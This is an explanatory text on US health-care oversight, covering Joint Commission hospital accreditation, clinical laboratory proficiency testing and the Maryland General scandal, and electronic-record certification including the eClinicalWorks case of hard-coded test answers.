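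It still failed the test every year, with rates of about 27 percent in 2000, 24 percent in 2001 and 22 percent in 2002, based on GAO's annual counts.

### An accreditor that Medicare could not discipline

Any other Medicare accreditor with those results would have faced a review of its approval. CMS could have put the accreditor on probation for a year and withdrawn approval if it did not improve. CMS could do neither to the Joint Commission's hospital programme, because Congress had named the Commission in the 1965 law. It could still take away an individual hospital's deemed status, as it did in 2000 with a California hospital that had no system for making sure its instruments were sterile.

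The Commission also never had to reapply for approval, so it did not have to show CMS its inspection methods or its surveyors' qualifications, and the public had no chance to comment on them. When the Commission applied in 1999 to accredit hospices, CMS made it agree to unannounced inspections, but for hospitals CMS could only make recommendations. In 2002 it made five on fire safety. The first was that qualified people, such as fire marshals or architects, should do the hospitals' self-assessments. The Commission disagreed, saying its own more general rule was sufficient.

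Meanwhile, CMS was checking less. It had aimed to conduct validation surveys at about 5 percent of the Commission's hospitals each year, with a target of 227 for 2002, but in 2003 it cut the target to about 1 percent, or 75 surveys. The 2004 target was 72, of which only 55 were to be the kind that could test the Commission's inspections. GAO calculated that shrinking the sample from 5 percent to 1 percent widened the margin of error, when estimating the share of accredited hospitals with a given deficiency, from 6 percentage points in either direction to 11.4. CMS made the cut just as the Commission was introducing a new inspection procedure, which the Commission had tested on hospitals that it picked or that volunteered.

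CMS estimated that restoring the 5 percent sample would cost between $2.6 million and $4.8 million a year. Even the higher figure was about one dollar for every $20,000 that Medicare paid accredited hospitals for inpatient care. GAO recommended restoring the sample. CMS agreed to seek the money but also wanted to look for cheaper methods, such as analysing the complaint investigations it already conducted.

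GAO also suggested that Congress give CMS the same power over the Joint Commission's hospital programme that it had over every other accreditor. O'Leary did not object, and wrote that the Commission had never asked for its special status and had not known in 1965 that Congress was drafting it. Adams (2004), in *Government report finds fault with Joint Commission*, reported that two legislators proposed tighter oversight within weeks. Congress ended the special status only in 2008, through the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act, and CMS has since been able to refuse or withdraw approval of the programme.

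### Rivals and reviews after 2008

The 2008 law put the Joint Commission on the same legal footing as its competitors. In September 2008 CMS approved a new hospital accreditor, DNV, a Norwegian organisation that started in 1864 by setting standards for insuring ships. CMS also approved the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality, whose members are mainly hospitals. The American Osteopathic Association's old hospital programme moved to a new owner and in 2020 merged into the Accreditation Commission for Health Care (ACHC). But the Joint Commission continued to dominate the hospital market, and its share barely changed between 2014 and 2019, according to *Memo on The Joint Commission* (Alpert, Li and Ham, 2022), written for a Harvard research group on health inequality.

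Alpert and colleagues blame the Commission's near-monopoly for protecting a system in which hospitals and doctors regulate themselves. But more competition might not help, because hospitals choose and pay their accreditors. When CMS asked for comments on accreditors' conflicts of interest, one respondent pointed out that an accreditor stricter than its rivals risks losing customers to them.

CMS now has to approve each accreditor, for at most six years at a time, and its reviews have found many problems. Accreditors of all kinds of health facilities submitted 22 applications between January 2017 and August 2021, according to CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). None of the 22 sets of standards initially matched Medicare's, and CMS sent back 14 applications over problems with inspection methods. CMS staff who watched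 inspections found surveyors reading too few medical records and accreditors that did not enforce their own deadlines for correcting faults.

The Joint Commission went through the same process in 2025. Before renewing its approval, CMS made it change its procedures so that surveyors would visit every inpatient location of a hospital instead of a sample, and inspect all smoke and fire barriers. Fire safety was therefore still a problem more than twenty years after GAO's study, but the government could now demand changes it had previously only recommended.

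The validation surveys showed no improvement. In fiscal year 2019 the average disparity rate for hospital accreditors was 42 percent, five points better than the year before but still more than twice the old 20 percent threshold. CMS now counts a whole inspection as disparate if the accreditor missed a single serious deficiency, so an accreditor that found four out of five scores the same as one that found none. For that reason, and because the 2019 figure covers all hospital accreditors, it is not strictly comparable with the Joint Commission's 24.6 percent. Still, at least 42 percent of the hospitals that the states reinspected had a serious deficiency that their accreditor had not cited.

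CMS suspended these follow-up inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed them when it published its 2026 rule. Since 2018 it has been trying a different method, in which state inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and assess its work. This removes the objection that the hospital may have changed between visits, but the accreditor's surveyors know they are being watched. GAO had raised this problem in 2004, when the Commission sent observers on its own pilot inspections, and had found in earlier work on nursing homes that inspectors may be more careful when observed. Joint visits can therefore show whether surveyors know how to inspect a hospital, but not how thoroughly they usually do it.

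### Whether accredited patients do better

Neither a validation survey nor an accreditor's pass rate measures whether patients recover. O'Leary made a similar argument in his reply to GAO, writing that improving care meant finding and fixing the deficiencies that would lead to poor results for patients, rather than counting deficiencies. The best evidence for accreditation would therefore be better patient results in accredited hospitals, but Alpert and colleagues report that recent studies cast doubt on whether accreditation works better than state inspection, and on whether the Joint Commission's accreditation works better than its competitors'.

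Such comparisons are hard to interpret. Unaccredited hospitals are mostly small and rural, and they differ from accredited ones in their equipment and patients. State agencies inspect the unaccredited hospitals, so a study that finds little difference between the two groups suggests that hospitals gain little by paying a private inspector instead of using the state's. It does not show that inspection is useless. To test that, researchers would need hospitals that nobody inspects, and all hospitals in Medicare are inspected.

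### The accreditor's consulting business

In 1986 the Joint Commission set up a nonprofit affiliate, later named Joint Commission Resources, which hospitals could hire to help them meet the standards the Commission inspected them against. By 2006 the affiliate had about 180 employees and also published the Commission's accreditation manuals. Grassley and Stark asked GAO to investigate the relationship between the two organizations.

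The two organisations were legally separate, but according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), the Commission appointed the affiliate's directors, could remove its chief executive without cause, and approved its budget. A reorganisation in 2003 ended the majority that the Commission's own board members had held on the affiliate's board, but it also increased the Commission's powers over the affiliate. The affiliate paid the Commission royalties on its publications and handed over money it did not need for its own operations, which came to about $3.2 million in 2004. CMS had no oversight of the affiliate.

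The two organisations tried to prevent conflicts of interest with a "firewall", a set of rules that began as guidelines in 1987 and that they rewrote extensively in 2003. Commission staff could not ask whether a hospital had hired the consultants. Consultants could not help a hospital challenge the Commission's findings or say that hiring them would influence an accreditation decision, and they had to leave immediately if surveyors arrived while they were at a hospital. Staff at the six client hospitals that GAO interviewed said that no consultant had hinted at favourable treatment, but six interviews are weak evidence.

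Although the firewall could keep surveyors from knowing which hospitals were clients, the Commission could still earn money when hospitals worried about its inspections. GAO took no position on whether this was a conflict of interest. GAO's director of healthcare issues told Modern Healthcare that readers would have to decide for themselves, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *Stark*. The Commission saw the findings as vindication.

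### The 2026 rule

The issue came back in September 2017, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into accreditors' performance and their consulting work. CMS investigated, and in December 2018 it asked the public whether accreditors should be selling advice to the organisations they inspect. About half of the 128 respondents, mostly accreditors and their clients, saw no conflict. They argued that nobody understood the standards better than the people who wrote them. The other half were individuals, patient advocates, provider associations and one accreditor. Some feared that an accreditor would overlook faults at a client's hospital to make its consultants look effective, and others that it would exaggerate faults to sell more advice.

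CMS was also concerned about surveyors' outside jobs. It had recently come across two cases in which a surveyor worked for a facility that the surveyor's accreditor was inspecting. Most accreditors also had board members with ties to accredited facilities, often as chief executives, and CMS asked whether this too was a conflict of interest.

CMS proposed new rules in February 2024 and published the final version in June 2026. Some accreditors argued that Congress had never given CMS power over their business practices, but CMS maintained that its oversight authority was broad enough. The rule still allows consulting, but an accreditor may not conduct mock inspections for a hospital before its first accreditation inspection or in the 12 months before a repeat one (CMS, 2026). A hospital on a three-year cycle can therefore buy advice from its own accreditor during two of those years, and it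 can hire an independent consultant or another accreditor at any time. CMS reasoned that advice soon after an inspection would help a hospital make lasting repairs, while advice just before the next one might produce only quick fixes.

The rule also requires accreditors to use the wording of the Medicare conditions as their minimum standards, though they can add stricter ones. This reverses the 1965 arrangement, in which Congress barred the government from asking more of hospitals than the Joint Commission did. Accreditors objected that they would have to rewrite their manuals. CMS replied that the accreditors' versions had often left out key parts of the federal requirements.

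Surveyors will have to take the same CMS training as state inspectors. CMS had also proposed replacing the rate of disparity with two new measures and requiring accreditors with poor scores to publish a correction plan. The final rule updates the performance measures and the validation programme.

The changes take effect on June 16, 2027. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors. ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) played down the rule, saying it contained very little that CMS had not already told accreditors.

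## Clinical laboratories: accreditation after the 1967 and 1988 laws

It is fairly easy to check whether a laboratory can measure blood sugar, and harder to tell from a hospital's records how well it treats its patients. To check a laboratory, someone sends it a solution with a known amount of glucose and compares its result with that amount. American pathologists, who direct many of the country's clinical laboratories, began testing each other's laboratories this way in the 1940s, well before they started accrediting them.

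### Comparing results between laboratories

In 1946 F. William Sunderman, a founding board member of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), led a survey of how accurately Pennsylvania laboratories made common chemical measurements. CAP ran a similar national survey in 1949, and about 500 of 650 participants sent back results. The samples contained glucose, urea, chloride and calcium in water, and cholesterol in chloroform, each at two concentrations. According to CAP's *First CAP Chemistry Survey*, the results varied so widely that the board put off publishing them until it knew how laboratories could improve. The board also feared that others would use the figures against pathologists. A similar fear of the press had led the surgeons to burn their list of hospitals a generation earlier.

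CAP began offering standard solutions in 1951 and ran its surveys more often. The surveys grew into proficiency testing, which federal law now requires of laboratories that perform anything beyond the simplest tests.

1. The laboratory enrols with a testing provider, which is a private company or state laboratory department that the government approves each year, and buys samples from it.
2. The provider sends the samples without disclosing what is in them.
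3. Laboratory staff test the samples alongside those of patients and in the same way. They may not pass them to another laboratory.
4. The laboratory reports its results, and the provider grades them.
5. The provider sends the scores to the government. A laboratory fails if its performance is unsatisfactory in two rounds in a row, or in two rounds out of three.

A laboratory that fails proficiency testing for a particular test may have to retrain its staff or stop offering that test. The congressional committee whose bill was the basis for the current law thought proficiency testing "should be the central element" in judging a laboratory, because it measured results rather than just the potential for good ones.

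One weakness of the method is that staff know which samples are the test, so they can take more care than usual, and dishonest laboratories can have someone else do the work. GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) describes three laboratories that had cheated by sending their samples elsewhere, according to COLA, an accreditor that mainly inspects laboratories in doctors' offices. The law requires a laboratory that intentionally sends its test samples elsewhere to lose its federal certificate for at least a year, but all three went on testing because they had started to correct the problem.

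### Voluntary accreditation and the 1967 law

The bylaws of the College of American Pathologists (CAP) had allowed it since 1946 to set standards for hospital laboratories and issue certificates, but it did not use this power until the 1960s. In 1962 its board approved an accreditation programme that CAP's *Establishment of CAP Laboratory Accreditation* describes as "strictly voluntary". Laboratories paid an annual fee, and none would be accredited merely because it was well established. By 1963, 222 had applied. CAP issued the first certificate in January 1964, to a laboratory in Birmingham, Alabama, and its first inspection checklist followed in 1965.

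Congress passed the first federal licensing law for clinical laboratories in December 1967. It covered only laboratories that solicited or received specimens in interstate commerce, according to the Legislative Reference Service's *Partnership for Health Act of 1967 (P.L. 90-174)* (1967). Hospital laboratories faced federal requirements through Medicare, but doctors who tested patients' blood in their own offices usually fell outside both systems.

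Federal regulations under the 1967 law recognised CAP's programme and described its standards as "equivalent to, or more stringent than" the government's own. This gave official standing to a private checklist that was two years old. The government had no duty to check regularly that the standards remained equivalent. In 1979 the Joint Commission announced that it would stop inspecting hospital laboratories that CAP had accredited, so the government was relying on one private accreditor that relied on another.

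### The 1988 law

In 1988 Congress held hearings on the deaths of women whose Pap smears had been misread. A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix that laboratory staff check under a microscope for signs of cancer. Sean Tunis, the chief clinical officer of CMS, told a House subcommittee that a second reason for new legislation was that small benchtop machines had spread testing to places that had not previously done any (Tunis 2004, *Laboratory Operations at Maryland General Hospital*).

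Congress passed the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* that October. Its provisions on smears suggest what legislators thought had gone wrong. The government had to limit the number of slides one person could examine in 24 hours, and laboratories had to record how many slides each person examined and how long it took. Laboratories also had to re-examine some slides that staff had judged normal and, if a new smear was abnormal, the patient's earlier ones. All screening had to take place on the premises of a certified laboratory, so staff could not take slides home.

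The law also required proficiency testing, including unannounced tests, of the individuals who read smears. Testing did not begin until 2005, about 13 years after the government issued its main regulations. Even then, CMS said it would not penalise laboratories whose staff failed in the first two years, provided they completed the testing. It wanted to give people time to get used to the programme, although it was worried by some of the initial failure rates.

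The most important provision bars anyone from accepting material from the human body for laboratory examination unless the laboratory has a federal certificate for that kind of test. There are a few exceptions, including forensic laboratories and research laboratories that do not report results on individual patients. A hospital can decline to meet the Conditions of Participation if it can operate without Medicare's money, but a laboratory that refuses a certificate cannot lawfully test patients' samples, whoever is paying.

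Accreditation remained optional. A laboratory can qualify for a certificate by passing a government inspection or by proving that an approved private body has accredited it. Congress required laboratories by law to qualify but let them choose who inspects them. For hospitals it had done nearly the reverse, naming the accreditor and capping the government's own requirements.

| Route | Who inspects | Requirements |
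|---|---|---|
| Simple tests only | Nobody, unless there is a complaint | Mainly the manufacturer's instructions |
| Government inspection | State agency under contract to CMS, every two years | Federal requirements |
| Private accreditation | One of the approved accreditors | The accreditor's own, at least as strict as the federal ones |
| Exempt state | New York or Washington state | The state's own, at least as strict as the federal ones |

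Most laboratories take the first route. In December 2005 the country had about 193,000 laboratories, and 157,000 of them, or 81 percent, performed only very simple tests or examined specimens under a microscope during a patient's visit. The other 36,000 had to be inspected. The inspected share had fallen from about 30 percent in 1998, partly because many doctors' offices had switched to simple tests.

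In September 1999, GAO counted 17,636 laboratories that used private accreditation to meet federal requirements, about a tenth of the 168,729 total. The share for hospitals was more than three quarters. But about 70 percent of laboratories had no routine inspections, so private accreditors were probably responsible for about a third of the laboratories that were routinely inspected. By 2004, CAP alone accredited about 6,000 laboratories, including many hospital laboratories, which can perform millions of tests a year.

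### Approving the accreditors

Under the 1988 law, only private nonprofit organisations can become approved accreditors. They must have qualified inspectors and standards at least as strict as the government's. They must also give the government 30 days' notice before changing those standards, and report within 30 days any laboratory that loses its accreditation. The government approved COLA in 1993, a specialist body for tissue-matching laboratories in 1994, and CAP, the Joint Commission and two others in 1995.

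To apply, an accreditor sets out its standards side by side with the federal ones, and CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compare them. Approval lasts at most six years. If the government withdraws it, the accreditor must tell its laboratories within ten days, and their certificates normally remain valid for another 60 days while they find another way to stay certified. This is more practical than Medicare's arrangement with the Joint Commission's hospital programme until 2008, because the government can dismiss an accreditor without closing the laboratories that depend on it.

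The law also requires an annual evaluation of each accreditor, based on inspections of enough of its laboratories to reasonably estimate its performance. CMS has state agencies reinspect about 5 percent of accredited laboratories each year, and it reviews any accreditor whose rate of disparity reaches 20 percent. It also used this measure for hospitals. Tunis told the subcommittee that no laboratory accreditor had come close to 20 percent.

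According to GAO's figures, the accreditor had missed a serious deficiency in 64 of the 1,371 validation reviews from 1999 to 2003, or 4.7 percent. That low rate is less reassuring than it seems, because state agencies reported serious deficiencies in only 6.3 percent of laboratories in their own inspections in 2004. If accredited laboratories were in roughly the same condition, an accreditor that missed every serious problem would have been caught doing so in only about 6 percent of reviews, so the threshold had the same flaw as in hospitals.

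### Maryland General Hospital

Maryland General, a hospital in Baltimore, tested patients for HIV and hepatitis on a Labotech analyser from June 2002 to August 2003. The machine's quality control readings showed that its results might be wrong. According to *Maryland lab case little to learn, lots to remember* (Paxton, 2005), an article in CAP's own magazine, staff altered the readings to bring them within the acceptable range and ignored confirmatory tests that contradicted the machine. The hospital sent about 460 patients results that it could not vouch for.

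Inspectors visited twice during those 14 months. State inspectors came in late 2002 to investigate a complaint that CMS later described as unrelated, and found serious deficiencies in quality assurance and in the laboratory director's performance. In April 2003 a 13-member team from CAP found nine deficiencies. One was that the medical director had failed to monitor quality control, according to Westgard's *Maryland General*. CAP renewed the laboratory's accreditation anyway and sent its standard certificate, with the words "Accredited with Distinction".

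Neither team discovered the false readings. Teresa Williams and several colleagues at the laboratory had complained anonymously to the state, without result. In December 2003 another employee, Kristin Turner, sent the state a written complaint specifically about the HIV and hepatitis tests. State inspectors confirmed it in January 2004.

Even then, the state did not give CMS its January findings until March 12, the day after the Baltimore Sun broke the story, and CAP learned of the problem from the newspaper. A joint federal and state team found six serious deficiencies that month, and on April 6 CMS stopped accepting CAP's accreditation as proof that the laboratory met federal requirements. CAP, which had approved the laboratory a year earlier, was the last to act. Its inspectors arrived on April 26, found much the same problems, and suspended accreditation of two departments for 30 days.

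Elijah Cummings, the district's congressman and a former patient at the hospital, told Congress in 2004 that retesting had confirmed the great majority of the HIV and hepatitis C results (*Introduction of the Clinical Laboratory Compliance Improvement Act of 2004*). By September the laboratory was back in compliance, according to The Advocate's *Maryland hospital lab is back in compliance after suspect HIV tests* (2004).

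Pathologists disagreed about how much to blame the inspections. Pennell Painter, a retired professor of pathology, told Paxton that nobody could reasonably expect a typical inspection to uncover something like this, and that the real safeguard was the technicians doing the tests. Kent Lewandrowski of Massachusetts General Hospital argued that the system was not designed to detect fraud, and that spending billions on new rules because of one hospital would be a mistake. They had a point, since supervisors had deliberately hidden the problems.

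Even without detecting the fraud, both inspection teams had found that nobody was properly supervising quality control, a weakness that made the false readings possible. The state accepted a plan of correction that Maryland General then failed to monitor, and CAP treated its own findings as minor. Later in 2004, another CAP-accredited laboratory in the state lost its accreditation and its licence over longstanding problems with tests for cervical cancer and sexually transmitted diseases.

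### GAO's 2006 review

Cummings, Senator Grassley and Representative Mark Souder asked GAO to find out whether the problems were more widespread. GAO could not determine how many laboratories had serious quality problems, because the inspecting organisations defined serious problems differently. The government classed 8 percent of its requirements as serious, COLA 20 percent, CAP 80 percent and the Joint Commission 100 percent.

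Proficiency testing was the only measure GAO could compare across all the organizations that inspected laboratories. Among laboratories that CAP inspected, the share that failed rose from 4.1 percent in 1999 to 6.8 percent in 2003. Among those the Joint Commission inspected, it rose from 6.6 to 7.8 percent. Failures fell among the doctors' office laboratories that COLA and the states mostly inspected, though GAO suspected that some of the worst had switched to tests that needed no inspection. COLA replied that this was encouraging, because laboratories that were beyond help had stopped doing difficult work. CMS pointed out that the share of all laboratories without a failure had risen from about 88 to 93 percent between 1998 and 2003. That improvement does not explain why hospital laboratories, which do far more tests, were failing more often.

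Most laboratories knew in advance when inspectors would come. New York gave no notice, but state agencies elsewhere could give up to two weeks, CAP gave about seven weeks and COLA twelve. Officials in two states described quality control records written in the same pen and handwriting throughout. A CAP inspector told GAO about a pathologist who had signed off on about three months of records the night before an inspection.

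CAP also relied mainly on volunteers, who worked in other laboratories that it accredited. A volunteer inspected about one laboratory a year, while full-time inspectors elsewhere inspected between 30 and 200. Two thirds of recent volunteer inspectors had received no formal training in the previous three to five years. The team leader was typically a pathologist who brought several employees, so a junior inspector who thought a fault was serious might have to contradict their boss. Until April 2006, CAP's rules did not stop competitors from inspecting each other, or inspectors from soliciting business afterwards from the laboratories they inspected. CAP objected that GAO had no evidence that its volunteers were less effective than professional inspectors. The objection was fair, and working laboratory staff may well know more about current methods, but it does not answer the concern about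 conflicts of interest.

GAO's figures also allow a direct test of joint inspections, which CMS has more recently been trying in hospitals. Federal inspectors reviewed state agencies' laboratory inspections either by accompanying the state inspectors or by visiting the laboratories later on their own.

| Type of review, 1999–2003 | Reviews | Found a serious deficiency the state had missed |
|---|---|---|
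| At the same time as the state inspection | 826 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Independent, afterwards | 274 | 13 (4.7%) |

The reviewers did not choose between joint and independent reviews at random, so the choice of method may not explain all of the difference, but the difference is very large. It fits GAO's earlier warning about observed inspectors, although the two sides may also have agreed on their findings during the joint reviews. The Joint Commission argued that the two methods gave similar results for accreditors, with missed deficiencies in an estimated 3 percent of joint reviews and 5 percent of independent ones. The estimate did not convince GAO, because CMS had not recorded how many reviews of each kind it had done.

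CMS rarely penalised laboratories. From 1998 to 2004 it proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 laboratories and imposed them on 501. It sanctioned 30 of the 274 laboratories that had the same serious deficiency on consecutive inspections. Eighty-one laboratories lost their accreditation in those years, and about half of them were still doing tests that required inspection. Dennis O'Leary of the Joint Commission opposed tougher sanctions, arguing that punishment encourages organisations to cover up their problems. Supervisors at Maryland General covered up theirs even though sanctions were rare.

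CMS was not using its power over the accreditors either. Its periodic reviews of whether their standards still matched the federal ones were about 40 months late on average, and accreditors continued to operate without a current approval. The Joint Commission introduced new laboratory standards in January 2004. When CMS examined them in depth more than a year later, it found several critical areas where they were weaker than the law required. CMS blamed a shortage of staff. The programme had a surplus of about $70 million from laboratories' fees, but a staffing limit in its part of the agency prevented it from hiring without special permission, which nobody had requested.

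### What changed afterwards

CAP and the Joint Commission began unannounced inspections of most hospital laboratories in 2006. CAP also planned compulsory training for its inspectors, starting with team leaders, and a database costing more than $9 million to identify problem laboratories. CMS began building a national database of complaints and accepted 11 of GAO's 13 recommendations, but it refused to require proficiency testing four times a year. The 1988 law requires that frequency unless there are technical and scientific reasons to test a particular procedure less often. CMS had set the requirement at three times a year for all but a few tests, and GAO concluded that it had no legal authority to make that change.

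The cheapest change had the clearest results. Some employees at Maryland General had not known that they could complain to CAP. From October 2004, CAP required every laboratory it accredited to post a notice giving a toll-free number and promising confidentiality. Complaints rose from 84 in 2003 to 170 in 2004 and 290 in the first eleven months of 2005. CAP confirmed 40 of the 2003 complaints and 70 of the 2004 ones, so the notices seem to have brought in real problems as well as unfounded complaints. The Joint Commission pointed out that its own laboratory complaints had risen from 44 in 2004 to 69 in 2005 even though it did not require a notice. But in July 2005 it had started requiring laboratories to teach staff how to report concerns, so the increase is little evidence against telling people where to complain.

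Complaints are hard to keep confidential in a small laboratory, where a complaint about a particular machine can reveal who made it. Williams and Turner's colleagues had feared for their jobs. In July 2004 CAP adopted a policy under which it could revoke the accreditation of a laboratory that threatened or retaliated against a worker who complained. Federal law offered no such protection, but CAP's policy covered only people whose employers had chosen it as their accreditor.

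Cummings's bill would have given every worker in a federally regulated laboratory the right to sue over retaliation. It would also have required unannounced inspections, with a fine of up to $2,000 for anyone who tipped off a laboratory. CMS, the states and the accreditors would have had to share their findings. Legislators proposed protection for laboratory workers again in 2005. When GAO published its review in June 2006, there was still no federal protection specifically for these workers, and officials in most of the ten states it had asked could not identify any state law that protected them.

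## Health-record software: certification tied to subsidy

The government came to rely on inspection programmes that surgeons and pathologists had already started, but for health-record software it asked the private sector to provide a certifier. An electronic health record is the program in which a doctor or hospital keeps patients' notes, prescriptions, orders and test results. In *Update on the Development of Interoperable Standards and Certification Processes*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Leavitt (2006) reported that fewer than 15 percent of American physicians had one in their offices in the mid-2000s, and that the installed systems could not exchange records with one another.

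President George W. Bush called for computerised health records in his January 2004 State of the Union address. In May he set up an office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), now the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), to promote them. In July the office's head, David Brailer, published a strategy that listed certification as a "key action" and challenged private industry to organise it.

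### A certifier founded on request

Three industry associations responded by funding and staffing the Certification Commission for Healthcare Information Technology (CCHIT). HHS's *HIT Certification* describes it as a "voluntary, private-sector organization" launched in July 2004, while CCHIT (2006) dated its own founding to September 2004. Eight more organisations joined as funders in June 2005. In September 2005, HHS gave CCHIT a three-year, $7.5 million contract to write certification criteria and develop an inspection process, so within about a year of its founding, CCHIT was doing largely government-commissioned work.

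CCHIT started with software for doctors' offices and planned to move on to hospitals and then to the networks that would connect them. It put its draft criteria through several rounds of public comment and a pilot test. Vendors could apply for testing every quarter. CCHIT revised the criteria each year and published a list of what it expected to require in later years, so vendors could plan.

Leavitt, who chaired CCHIT, told the senators that certification would speed up the adoption of health records, partly by making financial incentives and "regulatory relief" more available. Unlike the surgeons who wrote the Minimum Standard, CCHIT's leaders hoped from the beginning that the government would attach benefits to their certificate. The first benefit came within weeks of the testimony.

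### Legal protection for donated software

Many hospitals were willing to give record software to doctors who sent them patients, but doing so risked violating two federal laws. The Stark law bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services to an organisation with which they have a financial relationship, unless an exception applies. A hospital that bills for prohibited referrals must refund the money and can face civil penalties if it knowingly broke the law. The anti-kickback statute prohibits payments intended to generate business for federal health programmes.

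In August 2006 the government issued an exception to the Stark law and a matching safe harbour under the anti-kickback statute. CMS's *Physician Self-Referral Exceptions for Electronic Prescribing and Electronic Health Records Technology* (2006) lists the conditions for donating software. Among other things, doctors had to pay 15 percent of the donor's cost before receiving the software, hospitals could not base donations directly on the number of referrals, and doctors could not make a donation a condition of doing business with the hospital. The software also had to be interoperable, meaning able to exchange data with other systems accurately, securely and without changing the data's meaning.

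A hospital would have had trouble proving that last condition, so the rules treated software as interoperable if a certifier recognised by the Secretary of HHS had certified it within the 12 months before the donation. HHS recognised CCHIT as a certifier on October 26, 2006, about two weeks after the anti-kickback safe harbour (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2006) took effect.

CCHIT's certificate was convenient but not legally required, because uncertified software could still qualify if it was interoperable. But a hospital choosing between two similar products had good reason to give away the one with a recent certificate, so vendors had to renew their certificates to remain attractive to donors. The protection was due to expire at the end of 2013, but HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* extended the anti-kickback part to the end of 2021.

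### The 2009 subsidy

The economic stimulus law of 2009 made certification much more important. Its health technology provisions, known as the HITECH Act, offered doctors and hospitals incentive payments if they adopted certified software and made "meaningful use" of it. The payments totaled billions of dollars, and Medicare later cut its payments to those that did not meet these conditions. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) calls these measures "financial carrots and sticks".

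As in the hospital case, certification was a condition of payment, but here the government paid the doctors while the vendors had to pass the test. A vendor could lawfully sell an uncertified product, but any customer who bought it would lose the subsidy and later face the penalty. Certification was therefore effectively binding on any company that wanted to sell record software to ordinary American medical practices. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC still calls it "our voluntary Certification Program", which is legally correct.

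Whoever issued the certificates would now control access to the subsidy. In April 2009 the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, one of CCHIT's three founders, wrote to HHS urging it to recognise CCHIT "to ensure continuity". According to KFF Health News' *Health Information Technology Lobby Group Rallies Support for Certification Group*, critics objected to CCHIT's ties with the industry. Leavitt had been the society's chief medical officer before he ran CCHIT. The continuity argument had some merit, since CCHIT was the only recognised certifier and had certified nearly 200 products by 2010. But vendors and their associations had helped create the body that would judge vendors' products, much as the hospital association had helped run the Joint Commission.

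Congress had given the Joint Commission a privileged position by name, but HHS did not do the same for CCHIT. In March 2010, ONC and CMS announced that they would name more than one certifier, according to The Health Care Blog's *How Relevant Is CCHIT Certification in the HITECH Era* (2010). The system that followed divided the work CCHIT had done alone.

- HHS adopted the certification criteria through federal rulemaking.
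- ONC published procedures for testing software against them.
- Several private certifiers, authorised by ONC, tested products and issued certificates. Vendors could choose between them.
- In the permanent version of the programme, an accreditation body also had to approve the certifiers as competent.

ONC also merged the older recognition process into the new authorisation. Hospitals had previously needed CCHIT certification for legal protection when they donated software, but a certificate from any authorised certifier was now enough.

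The shared criteria and procedures addressed a weakness of hospital accreditation, where a strict accreditor can lose customers to a lenient one. Software certifiers could not win business by writing easier requirements, though they could still differ in how thoroughly they checked compliance.

CCHIT ceased all operations in 2014, according to LIMSWiki's *Certification Commission for Healthcare Information Technology*. The government had made the certification that CCHIT invented far more important, but the 2010 changes probably explain much of the closure. HHS now wrote the criteria, and CCHIT's competitors could issue certificates equivalent to its own. CCHIT was left with a testing business whose workload depended on a federal timetable it did not control.

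### Sixteen drug codes

To get a certificate, a vendor had to attest that its product met the federal criteria and then pass a certifier's test. eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company and one of the country's largest vendors, did both. In 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over how it had passed. No court found the company liable.

One requirement concerned standardised drug codes, which let different computer systems identify the same medicine. In *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks typed the 16 codes the test required directly into its software, instead of programming it to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The software then gave the right answers in the test without having the general ability the test was supposed to measure.

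The problem lay in how the criterion was tested, not in the criterion itself. ONC's *Test Procedure for §170.314(b)(3) Electronic prescribing* (2013) explained that certified software had to be able to use a code from RxNorm, the standard set of drug codes, wherever one existed. The certifier had to check this general requirement with a small number of examples, so a vendor that knew the examples needed to handle only those to pass.

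The government also alleged faults unrelated to the typed-in codes. The software did not accurately log what users did. In some situations it failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for dangerous drug interactions. It also did not meet the requirement that a practice be able to move its patients' data to another vendor's product. A short demonstration can easily miss faults that appear only in certain situations, even when the vendor is honest.

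The case came under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it has paid on false claims. eClinicalWorks had not claimed the subsidies itself, so the government's theory had several steps.

1. The company hid from its certifier that the software did not meet the criteria, and obtained a certificate.
2. Doctors bought the software and claimed federal incentive payments for using certified technology.
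3. The claims were false, because the software should not have had a certificate.
4. The company had caused the false claims, even though its customers had submitted them.

Under this theory, a vendor was liable for subsidies paid to its customers, which could far exceed the price of a certification test. The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for almost all of the $155 million, and a developer and two project managers paid between $15,000 and $50,000 each. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its product.

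The certifier uncovered none of this. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued under the Act's whistleblower provisions, and the government took up the case. Delaney received about $30 million. The laboratory workers at Maryland General, who had feared for their jobs when they complained, had no prospect of a comparable reward.

### What a published test can measure

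In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, health technology consultant Stanley Nachimson compared the case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were being tested and ran more cleanly until the test ended. eClinicalWorks allegedly used a simpler method, building the answers into its software, which meant the software did not need to detect the test. In both cases, the test results were a poor guide to how the product performed for customers.

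The certifier needed to vary the test questions, because a software vendor that knew the drug codes in advance already had the answers. A laboratory taking a proficiency test has less of an advantage, since it knows which samples to be careful with but not what is in them. Unannounced inspections help to catch hospitals that tidy up for a known date, but they would not have solved this problem, because the typed-in codes would have worked on any day.

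If a certifier had picked 16 drug codes at random after the vendor submitted its program, the chance of passing would have been the share of all codes that the program could handle, raised to the 16th power.

- A program that handled half of all codes would pass about once in 65,000 attempts.
- A program that handled 90 percent would pass almost one time in five.
- A program with only 16 codes typed into it would practically never pass.

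Random questions would therefore have defeated the alleged trick with almost no extra effort, but 16 are too few to guarantee that a product is thorough. To detect smaller gaps, a certifier would have to ask many more, which takes little effort when the test is automated.

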